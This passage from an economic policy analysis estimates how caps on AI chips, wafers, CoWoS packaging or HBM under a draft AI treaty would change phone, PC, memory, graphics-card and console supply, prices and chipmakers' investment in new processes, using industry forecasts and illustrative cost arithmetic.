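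Yet Apple still had a record September quarter, with revenue up 12 percent to $114.5 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Supply constraints may also explain less than Apple implied. Liu (2026), in *Apple's results mask uncertain demand as supply constraints ease*, cites supply-chain sources who say Apple is less confident about sales volumes for its 2026 products than it suggested to investors. Apple blamed the cost of memory when it forecast a lower profit margin for the holiday quarter, according to The Irish Times' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026).

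For other phone makers, there is more evidence of weak demand than of a wafer shortage. Chiam and colleagues expected expensive memory to raise phone prices and reduce sales, leading phone companies to cut wafer orders and AI companies to take the capacity. TSMC's revenue from phone chips did fall 4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though it rose 10 percent in the third. In July Wei said higher component prices were hurting demand for consumer products. A phone company that cancels wafers because it cannot sell enough phones has not been outbid for them, even if AI demand is why memory is expensive.

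TSMC also has reasons not to let AI companies take all its wafers. Culpium argues that Apple remains valuable because it buys many kinds of chip from at least a dozen TSMC plants, and because AI demand may eventually slow. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projected that Apple would spend about $27 billion at TSMC in 2026, against about $33 billion for Nvidia. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple spent about $24 billion there in 2025.

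The evidence suggests that Apple faced a limited shortage, but it does not show that phone and PC makers as a group would have bought many more wafers if AI companies had wanted fewer.

### What a cap would do to the 3 nm lines

If an output cap halved AI's use of 3 nm wafers, and production of the processors and networking chips that accompany accelerators fell in proportion, about 600,000 wafers a year would become available. That is more than the 437,000 that phones now use. At 550 good dies per wafer, the freed wafers could make 330 million phone processors a year, on top of the roughly 240 million that phones' current share can supply.

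Phone makers would not want nearly that many. Chiam and colleagues describe the markets for phones and PCs as saturated, and each extra phone would also need memory and a screen. Apple might get all the 3 nm chips it wanted, and companies that had kept an old processor for another year might replace it sooner. TSMC would probably have to slow its new plants, leave some lines idle, or cut prices to attract further orders. Even a large cut in chip prices would take only a few dollars off the cost of a phone.

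The benefit could be larger in 2027. If output were 2 million wafers and AI took the forecast 86 percent, 280,000 would be left for everyone else. A cap that kept AI at 60 percent would leave 800,000. The difference overstates the loss that the cap would prevent, because many phones will have moved to 2 nm by choice. But some products will stay on 3 nm, and Chiam and colleagues doubt that TSMC can meet all the demand for them.

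A cap on wafers would hurt phone and PC makers more than an output cap of the same size would help them. Suppose the wafer cap removed a tenth of 3 nm output, or 200,000 wafers a year. If TSMC cut every customer's supply by the same proportion, phones would lose about 44,000 wafers, enough for 24 million processors. If AI companies kept all their wafers, other customers would lose a quarter of theirs. Weak demand would soften the loss for cheap phones, but Apple was already short of chips in 2026. Chiam and colleagues expect a lack of clean-room space to hold back new production for two years.

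### Would a cap on packaging do the least harm?

Advanced packaging looks like a better place for an input cap because AI chips use nearly all CoWoS capacity. AI companies would have little reason to order dies they could not package, so a limit on CoWoS should also free wafers for other products.

Phones also use advanced packaging, but a different kind. Apple's phone processors use integrated fan-out (InFO), which keeps the phone thin by putting ordinary DRAM on top of the processor, whereas CoWoS puts HBM beside it. Kundojjala and colleagues report that TSMC does the two kinds of packaging in different plants, and that Apple and Nvidia do not compete for the same lines. A cap on CoWoS alone would not affect phone packaging, but a cap on all advanced packaging could stop phone production even if processor dies were plentiful.

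The remaining users of CoWoS are mostly specialised. They have included makers of programmable chips for telecoms and industrial equipment, and Fujitsu, whose A64FX processor runs the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A cap could hurt these users badly. Suppose AI companies use 92 of every 100 units of CoWoS capacity and governments allow only 50. A proportional cut would leave the small users with 4 of their 8 units. If AI companies outbid them for all 50, they would get nothing. Governments could prevent this by reserving capacity for the small users, but would need rules about who qualified.

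AI companies could also send packaging work elsewhere. TSMC has passed some CoWoS work to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor. Intel offers a rival method called EMIB, which Google and Amazon have begun to use for their AI chips. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* notes that a cloud company can send packaging to Intel without having Intel make its most important dies. Wei welcomes the competition, because a packaging shortage limits how many wafers TSMC can sell.

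A cap would therefore have to cover every company that can package an accelerator, and the more companies it covered, the more ordinary products it would affect. Intel uses advanced packaging for its own laptop and server processors, and AMD uses another TSMC method, system on integrated chips (SoIC), to stack extra memory on some gaming processors. Inspectors could exempt these products, but they would then have to judge finished chips one by one, much as they would under an output cap.

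A limit on the number of packages, like a limit on the number of AI chips, would give designers a reason to make each one larger. TSMC already makes packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing packages of nine and fourteen times that area, according to 张. A limit on total packaging area would avoid this problem.

A packaging cap would also not free any wafers if companies kept making dies and stored them. Storing dies is expensive, and a company would do it only if it expected the cap to end or hoped to package the dies secretly. But a government planning to leave the agreement might pay for a stockpile. Inspectors would have to count dies at the wafer plants to detect the stockpile.

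How strict the cap would need to be depends on whether packaging is still the main limit on AI chip production. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought packaging shortages were easing and 3 nm wafers had become the tighter constraint, but Wei still reported a packaging shortage in July.

For phone and PC buyers, a cap on CoWoS packaging and its close substitutes would be far safer than a cap on leading-edge wafers. An output cap would be safer still, since it would also avoid restricting specialised users of CoWoS. The packaging cap's advantage over a wafer cap may shrink. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple's most powerful Mac processors to adopt SoIC and another new packaging method, which would put Apple in competition with AI companies for space in the same TSMC plants.

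## Would memory, graphics cards and consoles become cheaper?

A cap on AI accelerators would probably make memory cheaper than it would otherwise be, because memory makers could use HBM wafers for ordinary DRAM. The effect would be modest, because halving HBM production would add roughly an eighth to the supply of ordinary DRAM, and cloud companies would compete for the extra supply with the makers of phones, PCs and consoles.

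The best evidence is the memory shortage that began in late 2025, in which AI data centres and ordinary buyers have competed for the same wafers. The shortage shows what happens when AI takes more memory, so the effect of AI taking less has to be inferred.

### How the shortage developed

Brecher reports in *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops* that memory prices have driven up the cost of phones and laptops since October 2025. That December, the market-research firm IDC blamed AI data centres in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had moved much of their limited clean-room space from consumer memory to HBM and large DDR5 modules for servers. IDC expected DRAM supply to grow by 16 percent in 2026, less than in a normal year.

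Phone and PC makers stocked up before prices rose further. Large AI customers had also acted early. Micron had allocated all its HBM for 2026 before the year began, according to S&P Global (2026).

IDC first expected a mild effect on consumers, then revised its forecasts for 2026 several times. The table starts with the worse of two scenarios from December 2025. The February figures come from Popal and Jeronimo (2026) and IDC (2026), and the August figures from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). The latest figures are from December 2026, as reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

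| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 | PC shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (pessimistic) | −5.2% | +6 to 8% | −8.9% |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +14% | −11.3% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | +27.6% | – |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | +28.7% | −13.9% |

Phone sales in 2026 have held up slightly better than IDC predicted in August, but its forecast for 2027 has worsened. IDC now expects 953 million phones that year, the first total below a billion since 2012, and 227 million PCs, the fewest since 2005. By October 2026, worldwide PC shipments had already fallen 20 percent in 12 months, according to *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent* (Hale, 2026).

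Memory prices have risen much faster than device prices. Average DRAM prices rose 47 percent and flash prices 63 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC figures in TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). TrendForce then forecast that DRAM contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with memory makers, would rise another 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter, as reported in TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). For the fourth quarter, it forecast increases of 10 to 15 percent for conventional DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for flash, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). IDC and TrendForce measure prices differently, but together their figures imply that DRAM prices nearly doubled in nine months.

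Most DRAM revenue now comes from ordinary memory rather than HBM. In its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in December 2025, Micron said it expected annual industry-wide HBM sales to grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, more than the whole DRAM market of 2024. DRAM makers took in over $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Even if HBM sales had already reached the 2028 forecast, or about $25 billion a quarter, they would make up only about 13 percent of that revenue.

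### Why cheap phones suffered most

IDC estimated that in late 2025 memory made up 15 to 20 percent of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone and 10 to 15 percent in an expensive one. Makers of cheap phones also have thin profit margins, so they have to pass most of a price rise on to buyers. In February, Popal and Jeronimo judged that phones below $100, a market of 171 million devices, had become "permanently uneconomical". They expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 but not to return to their old level.

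IDC now expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). The loss falls mainly on poorer countries. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that phone shipments would fall 23 percent in the Middle East and Africa in 2026, but only 6.3 percent in North America, where most phones cost more than $800.

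Apple has lost far fewer sales than its rivals. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall 2.8 percent in 2027, compared with 15.8 percent for Android phones. One reason may be that Apple can secure memory 12 to 24 months in advance.

The disappearance of cheap phones also raises the average price, even if no phone becomes more expensive. IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, which implies an average of about $455 in 2025. If phones below $200 cost $130 on average, the other phones sold in 2025 must have averaged about $690. If neither price changed, the smaller share of cheap phones in 2027 would raise the overall average to about $585. More than half of the expected increase could therefore come from a change in which phones people buy.

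Buyers may still have lost a lot. Total phone shipments would fall by 314 million between 2025 and 2027, while shipments of phones below $200 would fall by 353 million, so shipments of phones costing $200 or more would rise by about 39 million. Some of these phones would previously have cost less than $200, and others would go to people who had to buy a better phone than they wanted. Many more people would keep an old phone, buy a used one or go without.

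PC prices have also risen. Brecher reports that the average PC cost 34.8 percent more in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Windows laptops in North America cost 60.5 percent more.

### Why HBM takes three times as many wafers

In mid-2026 Micron's operations chief, Manish Bhatia, said HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, according to S&P Global. The ratio is rising with each generation of HBM.

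Part of the difference comes from the design of the dies. Thousands of vertical connections carry data through each die in an HBM stack. These connections and the circuits around them take up space that could have held memory cells, so an HBM die stores fewer bits per square millimetre than a DDR5 die.

The rest comes from stacking. A memory maker can discard a faulty DDR5 die and sell the others, but one bad die or joint can ruin a whole HBM stack. The overall ratio is roughly:

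wafer ratio = relative area per bit / share of stacks that work

Suppose HBM needs twice the area per bit, and each die in a stack of 12 has a 96.7 percent chance of surviving assembly. About 67 percent of stacks will work (0.967^12), and the wafer ratio is 2 / 0.67, or about 3. With 16 dies in the stack, only 58 percent will work and the ratio rises to 3.4. These inputs are illustrative, but taller stacks tend to use more wafers per gigabyte because one failed die can ruin the whole stack.

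### What if HBM production halved?

The result depends mainly on how many DRAM wafers HBM uses. TrendForce's forecast that AI would take nearly 20 percent of DRAM supply in 2026 is only a rough guide, because it also counts GDDR7. If HBM takes a share h of all DRAM wafers, halving it raises the supply of ordinary DRAM by:

(h / 2) / (1 − h)

The table gives the result for three possible shares and assumes that every freed wafer goes to ordinary DRAM.

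| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | Wafers freed, out of 100 | Increase in ordinary DRAM | Increase in all DRAM, including HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5 | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 10 | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| 25% | 12.5 | 16.7% | 10.0% |

The last column, measured in gigabytes, uses the three-to-one ratio. Total DRAM output rises because three gigabytes of ordinary memory replace each gigabyte of HBM. With a 20 percent share, halving HBM would produce a one-time increase of about half the supply growth that IDC expected for 2026, or about six months of growth.

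Memory prices could fall by a larger percentage than supply rises, because device makers cannot easily change how much memory they use. Suppose a 1 percent rise in the price of memory reduces demand by half a percent. A 12.5 percent increase in supply would then lower the price by about 21 percent. Khan (2026), in *AMD Warns DDR5 Prices Won't Return To Normal Until 2028*, reported that DDR5 cost four to five times as much as usual in June 2026. A 21 percent cut would lower a price of 4.5 times the usual level to about 3.6 times.

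The saving on a phone would be noticeable but small. If a mid-range phone had $200 worth of parts in late 2025, including $35 of memory, and the price of memory has since tripled, the parts now cost $270. A 21 percent fall in memory prices would save $22, less than a third of the $70 increase.

An output cap would also weaken the price floor that HBM sets for ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM, a wafer of ordinary DRAM brings in the same revenue at $8 to $15 per gigabyte. Below that price, memory makers would normally switch to HBM, but a cap on accelerators would limit how much HBM they could sell.

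### How long would lower prices take?

Buyers might wait nine months to a year for most of the benefit. Memory makers could start making ordinary DRAM on the freed lines fairly quickly, but a wafer takes around three months to process, and wafers already in the plant would still become HBM. They would also need enough capacity to package and test the extra chips. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), citing TrendForce's research, reports that in late 2026 memory makers were already struggling to match their mix of server modules to demand because they lacked components, packaging capacity and flexibility in their DRAM lines.

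Device makers would then have to use up the memory they had already bought. Brecher reports that PC makers are still selling machines with memory and storage bought at lower prices, and that IDC expects these stocks to run out before Christmas 2027. After a cap, stocks of memory bought at high prices could similarly delay price cuts.

Expectations about the cap could speed up or delay any fall in prices. If governments announced the cap well in advance, memory makers could prepare to switch production, and phone makers might stop hoarding. But AI companies might rush to buy accelerators before the cap began, which would make the shortage worse for a while.

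Forecasters disagree about how tight supply would be without a cap. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, with quarterly increases slowing to between zero and 5 percent in the fourth, which would add 8 to 31 percent over the year. It expects prices to fall in 2028, sooner than memory makers do (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to be much tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). IDC expects phone prices to peak in the second quarter of 2028. A cap that began in 2027 would therefore help buyers during a severe shortage, while one that began in 2029 might come after new plants had lowered prices.

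### Who would buy the extra memory?

AI companies might buy much of it themselves, because HBM is only part of the memory they need. According to Yicai, contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because North American cloud companies ordered more ordinary server modules. TrendForce links demand for these modules to AI agents, which do much of their work on general-purpose servers. An output cap would not cover such servers.

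Cloud companies also have far more to spend than phone makers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory and flash will make up 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. TrendForce also expects their total capital spending to rise by half in 2027, so their spending on memory and flash would more than double, and the rest would fall slightly.

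How much other buyers would gain depends on who gets the freed wafers. TechSpot reports IDC's estimate that AI customers have secured about half of all memory capacity. Suppose they have 50 of every 100 DRAM wafers, 20 for HBM and 30 for ordinary DRAM, and everyone else has the other 50. Halving HBM frees 10 wafers. If other buyers get all 10, they have 20 percent more memory. If the two groups share them in proportion to their current use of ordinary DRAM, other buyers get 12.5 percent more. If cloud companies outbid everyone else for all 10, other buyers get nothing extra.

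A cap would also reduce the number of new AI servers, each of which needs ordinary DRAM as well as the memory in its accelerators. If 10 of the 30 ordinary wafers went to new AI servers, halving the number of those servers would free another five wafers, and other buyers could get up to 30 percent more memory. But existing data centres would keep running, and their owners might want more memory than before. With new accelerators scarce, they would have reason to add DRAM and flash wherever that helped existing machines do more work.

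Some server owners have also been buying less memory than they want. Since the first half of 2026, cloud companies and server makers have replaced some 96 GB and 128 GB modules with 32 GB and 64 GB ones, according to Swain. If prices fell, they would probably go back to larger modules.

Contracts would delay the benefit for many buyers. By October 2026, Micron had committed more than 75 percent of its 2027 output, much of it under multi-year contracts that require customers to pay even if they do not take delivery. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that such agreements are likely to worsen the shortage in 2027. PC makers may get less DRAM that year than in 2026 because memory makers are moving capacity to servers.

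But contracts could also make the first price cuts larger for buyers without them. Suppose a memory maker has sold 75 of its 100 wafers in advance, including all 20 of its HBM wafers, and a cap cancels half of the HBM orders. The maker now has 35 wafers to sell freely instead of 25, or 40 percent more. Small PC assemblers and companies that sell memory modules to the public would benefit first. Larger customers might have to wait, because some of their contracts keep the price within a set range.

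Memory makers could also choose to produce less. An earlier section found little evidence that chipmakers would leave lines idle, but IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) describes the large memory producers as managing output carefully and letting prices reflect scarcity "rather than racing to fill every wafer". This is an analyst's reading, not proof of idle capacity. Still, producers that hold back during a boom would have even more reason to do so if a cap took away some of their best customers.

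*Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC analysts also expect no rebound in PC sales even if AI demand weakens. Long contracts are one plausible reason. Another is that many people replaced their PCs around October 2025, when support for Windows 10 ended, and do not need new ones yet.

### Graphics cards

Graphics cards use GDDR, a type of DRAM designed for fast transfers. Nvidia's newest gaming cards use GDDR7, and AMD's Radeon RX 9000 cards, introduced in 2025, use the older GDDR6. Both types of memory are scarce. TrendForce reports that suppliers are phasing out GDDR6, even though some PC brands want to return to it to save money. GDDR7 output is limited because memory makers prefer to use their advanced lines for server DRAM, and AI chips now account for most of the growth in demand for it.

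Prices have risen sharply as a result, and Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, sees little prospect of improvement. Cheap cards are especially hard to supply. In August 2026 the card manufacturer PC Partner warned that shortages of entry-level models would worsen, mainly because GDDR6 and GDDR7 memory is scarce, according to TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026).

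TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason* describes one analyst's rival theory that Nvidia is deliberately "channel stuffing". The term usually means shipping distributors more goods than they can sell, which would not by itself explain a shortage. PC Partner's account fits better with what TrendForce reports about memory.

Nvidia and AMD divide their supplies between gamers and data centres at several stages. Their largest AI accelerators use different dies from gaming cards, so the companies first decide how many wafers to order for each design. Nvidia also uses some gaming designs in professional cards. The RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of GDDR7, while the RTX PRO 6000, built around the same die design, has 96 GB. The memory in one RTX PRO 6000 could supply three RTX 5090s or twelve entry-level cards with 8 GB each. If Nvidia made $60 on each entry-level card,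 it would make $720 on twelve, probably much less than it makes on one professional card that sells for thousands of dollars.

Customers may want about $100 billion more from Nvidia in 2027 than it can produce, mostly for AI, according to Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*. If an output cap prevented Nvidia from filling those AI orders, it would have a strong reason to use its wafers for gaming cards instead. Memory makers could use some of the wafers freed from HBM for GDDR7. Gaming cards would then become cheaper, unless AI companies bought them as substitutes for accelerators.

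AMD's current cards would benefit less directly because they use GDDR6. More DRAM capacity would help them only if memory makers decided to keep producing GDDR6, and makers that have planned to end production may not reverse that plan for a temporary gain.

### Consoles

Consoles depend on the same kinds of memory. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X each have 16 GB of GDDR6, and the Nintendo Switch 2 has 12 GB of LPDDR5X, the low-power DRAM used in phones. Console makers can't respond to higher memory prices by selling a model with less memory, as laptop makers can, because developers write games for a fixed amount.

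Suppose GDDR6 cost $5 per gigabyte before the shortage and now costs $10. The 16 gigabytes in a PlayStation 5 would have gone from $80 to $160. A 21 percent fall in the memory price would then save about $34 per console. Console makers often sell their machines at a low profit or a loss and earn more from games, so they might keep the saving instead of cutting the console's price.

The PlayStation 5 and Xbox would gain little from spare capacity on TSMC's 3 nm lines, because their processors use older processes. For the next few years, a cap would affect their prices mainly through memory. It would help the Switch 2 sooner than the other two, because memory makers still produce its memory, LPDDR5X, in large quantities and do not plan to stop.

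### A cap on accelerators or a cap on HBM?

Either cap would free DRAM wafers at first, but AI companies would respond differently to each. Under a cap on HBM alone, they could build accelerators with other memory. In 2025 Nvidia announced one such chip, the Rubin CPX, with 128 GB of GDDR7. Nvidia's Grace server processors already use LPDDR5X, so AI data centres and phones also draw on the same memory supply.

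In the earlier example, halving HBM frees 10 of 100 DRAM wafers. Replacing the lost HBM gigabyte for gigabyte with GDDR7 would take about 3.3 wafers, if GDDR7 needs as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM. Other buyers could still get the remaining 6.7 wafers, which would give them 13 percent more memory than before. But if GDDR7 had previously used only three wafers, demand for it would have more than doubled. PC memory could therefore become cheaper while graphics cards became more expensive, at least until memory makers had shifted more lines to GDDR7.

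A cap on accelerators would avoid this problem if it also covered AI chips that use GDDR7. But it would not limit how much HBM designers put on each chip, even if governments set the cap in H100-equivalents, since that unit measures arithmetic speed, not memory. Designers would have good reason to add memory, because a chip with more of it can run larger models.

The two caps would work better together. A limit on accelerators would discourage AI companies from switching to GDDR7, and a limit on HBM would stop them from using more memory in each chip. The HBM limit would also have to cover Chinese producers such as CXMT, or they could supply what Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron no longer made.

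A cap on all DRAM wafers would hurt consumers far more than either, much as a cap on leading-edge wafers would. If governments removed 10 of the 100 wafers and AI companies kept the 50 they had secured, everyone else would lose a fifth of their memory during a shortage.

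## Would ordinary chips keep improving if AI paid for less of the industry's investment?

Phone, PC and memory chips would probably keep improving if a cap reduced AI orders, but more slowly, because fewer buyers would share the cost of each new manufacturing process. They might stop improving if governments also banned research into new processes, which MIRI's draft treaty could require. Either effect would take years to appear in new products. A memory plant often takes three to five years to build and bring to full production, according to Deloitte. TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new process, build the plants and reach high volumes.

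### How much investment AI supports

Chipmakers do not publish how much of their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, depends on AI, but the rise in that spending since 2024 gives a rough idea. TSMC spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its 2026 budget is $60 to $64 billion, which it left unchanged in October when it raised its sales forecast, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). For 2027, 张 reports an average analyst forecast of $75 billion and one as high as $90 billion.

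AI accounts for about half of TSMC's 2026 budget if the company's spending would otherwise have stayed at its 2024 level. The true share could be higher, because some of the 2024 spending also served AI, or lower, because equipment has become more expensive and phone makers also wanted 2 nm chips.

TSMC's revenue forecasts suggest that AI matters even more to its future plans. In January 2026 the company expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year between 2024 and 2029, and total revenue by about 25 percent a year. At those rates, accelerator revenue would rise from roughly $22 billion in 2025 to $134 billion in 2029 and account for almost three quarters of TSMC's growth. Other revenue would still grow by nearly 9 percent a year, though part of that growth would come from other chips in AI data centres.

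Memory makers have raised their spending even faster. Deloitte expects the three largest, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, to spend nearly 340 percent more in 2027 than in 2024, or more than four times as much. If they would otherwise have kept spending at their 2024 level, the boom accounts for over three quarters of their 2027 spending. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that Micron planned to spend more than $25 billion in fiscal 2026 and at least $10 billion more the next year. By December, analysts expected it to spend about $55 billion in fiscal 2027, according to *美光：2027年近半资本开支盖厂房，位元供给增速仍只有20%出头* (李, 2026). *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董) reports that SK Hynix has also promised a large increase in 2027.

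Data centres account for more than half of demand for DRAM and flash, measured in bits, for the first time in 2026, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). Data-centre owners also take on some of the risk of new plants. Customers had backed 26 of Micron's long-term agreements with $32 billion in deposits and other financial commitments, according to 李. SK Hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under such agreements, and its operating profit was 80 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. A cap would reduce the profits that memory makers use to pay for new plants, as well as the orders that justify building them.

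### The cost of a wafer with and without AI

A chipmaker pays to develop a process once, however many wafers it then sells. The average cost of a wafer is roughly:

cost per wafer = D / N + K + V

D is the cost of developing the process, and N is the number of wafers sold over its life. K is the cost of plants and equipment per wafer, and V covers materials, energy and labour.

TSMC spent $30 billion on research and development in the five years to 2025, across all its processes. Suppose one new process costs $20 billion to develop, K is $8,000 and V is $4,000. The manufacturer sells 2 million wafers a year for five years, and 60 percent of them are for AI, which is about AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026.

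| | No cap | AI wafers halved | No AI wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers sold over five years | 10 million | 7 million | 4 million |
| Development cost per wafer | $2,000 | $2,857 | $5,000 |
| Plants and equipment per wafer | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Materials, energy and labour per wafer | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total cost per wafer | $14,000 | $14,857 | $17,000 |

Halving the number of wafers made for AI raises the cost of each remaining wafer by 6 percent, and eliminating them raises it by 21 percent. Each wafer yields 550 working phone processors, so even the larger increase adds only about $5 to the cost of a phone.

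But $5 matters more to the economics of a new process than to the price of a phone. TSMC expects its 1.4 nm process, called A14, to fit close to 20 percent more circuitry into the same area than its 2 nm process, so a phone company could get about 20 percent more processors from each wafer. If the wafer also costs 21 percent more because AI companies no longer share the development cost, the processors would be no cheaper. The company would then switch only for the new process's speed or lower power use.

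The table assumes that TSMC builds only the plants it needs. If a cap removed all AI orders after TSMC had built plants for 10 million wafers, the equipment would cost $20,000 for each wafer sold. TSMC could not pass the cost of the unused plants on to phone companies, so it would probably sell the spare capacity cheaply and absorb the loss. Phone chips could then become cheaper for a few years while TSMC postponed its next process.

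### Could phones pay for new processes again?

Phone sales paid for much of this progress before AI did. TSMC began volume production on its 5 nm process in 2020 and its 3 nm process in 2022, with Apple as the main early customer. Since a process takes at least five years to develop, TSMC must also have started work on 2 nm, which entered mass production in late 2025, before the AI boom. TSMC's capacity used to grow by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*), which was enough to keep phones improving.

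TSMC's revenue excluding AI accelerators was about $100 billion in 2025, more than its total revenue of about $90 billion in 2024. Customers outside AI could probably support a budget like 2024's, even without the revenue from the processors and networking chips that AI data centres buy.

However, the same budget would buy less capacity. TSMC says 2 nm capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3 nm capacity, and that A14 will cost even more.

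In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from the early 2010s, the pseudonymous writer Gwern saw this trend as a weak point in Moore's law, the long-running tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Gwern considered whether governments could delay the emulation of human brains in software by regulating chip factories. According to the essay, a new plant cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and Gwern suggests that a leading plant could cost $100 billion by the 2020s or 2030s. As costs rose, the number of manufacturers fell from about 20 offering a 130 nm process to five offering a 22 or 20 nm one.

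Rising costs do not always stop progress. The essay also quotes a 2003 article which pointed out that, under an earlier rule of thumb, plants should have cost $10 billion each by then. They cost about $2 billion, no more than in the late 1990s, and each produced more. An expensive plant can still be a good investment if it makes enough valuable chips.

The argument that progress would stall depends on how many buyers would move to each new process. In the example without AI, 4 million wafers share the $20 billion development cost. If the next process costs $40 billion to develop, the share rises to $10,000 per wafer, or about $18 per phone processor. If that increase leads half of the buyers to stay on the old process, the share for the remaining 2 million wafers doubles to $20,000 each, or $36 per processor, and more buyers may drop out. Samsung and Intel would face the same problem with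 fewer customers, so one or both might stop developing new processes, leaving TSMC with less competition.

Before that point, longer gaps between generations seem more likely than a stall. At the original contribution of $2,000 a wafer, customers outside AI would need 12.5 years to repay $20 billion, compared with five years when AI companies share the cost. At $4,000 a wafer, they would need just over six years. Makers of expensive phones could afford the increase, which would add less than $4 to each processor.

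A cap that left AI companies with a reduced supply would do less damage than the last column of the table suggests. Companies that could buy only a fixed number of chips would want the best ones, and might pay more per wafer for a new process. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would weaken that incentive.

### What chipmakers cut in past downturns

Demand for memory chips fell suddenly in 2022 and 2023, when sales of phones and PCs dropped after the pandemic. Micron's revenue halved, from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023. The company cut its capital spending from about $12 billion to about $7 billion but kept research spending at about $3.1 billion. It also slowed production on its newest DRAM process and postponed the next one from 2024 to 2025. SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, while Samsung kept its spending roughly level.

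TSMC cut much less. Its published totals imply that it spent about $30 billion in 2023, compared with an average of $33 billion in the two previous years. It spent about the same in 2024, and its 2 nm process still reached mass production in 2025.

Intel saved money in an earlier slump by halting work on Fab 42 in Arizona in January 2014, after about $1 billion of construction. The plant had been planned as one of the most advanced in the world. Intel resumed the project three years later and opened the plant in 2020. Micron is now planning for similar flexibility. According to 李, buildings will take nearly half of Micron's capital spending in fiscal 2027, up from about a third in 2026, and the company will install equipment in stages as demand appears. If a cap reduced HBM orders, Micron could leave some of those buildings empty.

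These cases suggest that chipmakers first stop buying equipment, then delay the next process, and protect research for as long as they can. But these chipmakers expected demand to return. MIRI's agreement could last for decades, and a company that keeps its researchers through a two-year slump might not keep them all under a long-term cap.

### Would a ban on fabrication research spare phones?

Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty would restrict "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components", as well as the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues want to prevent new ways of making chips that inspectors could not track. They also argue that more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide, because it would use less electricity. The treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as controlled, which governments would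 monitor, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

The article covers only research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Unless officials defined "AI-relevant" very narrowly, the restriction would cover the processes that phones depend on, even if a phone company argued that a better phone processor does neither. A process that makes phone processors more efficient usually does the same for accelerators. TSMC reports strong interest in its A14 process from both phone and AI customers, and a denser DRAM process can improve both phone memory and HBM.

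The restriction on chip design is easier to limit to AI, but doing so is still hard because the draft's examples of AI chips include graphics processors and neural processing units (NPUs), and most new phone processors contain both. Officials would have to decide whether Apple could improve the NPU in an iPhone, which the draft leaves to a later annex.

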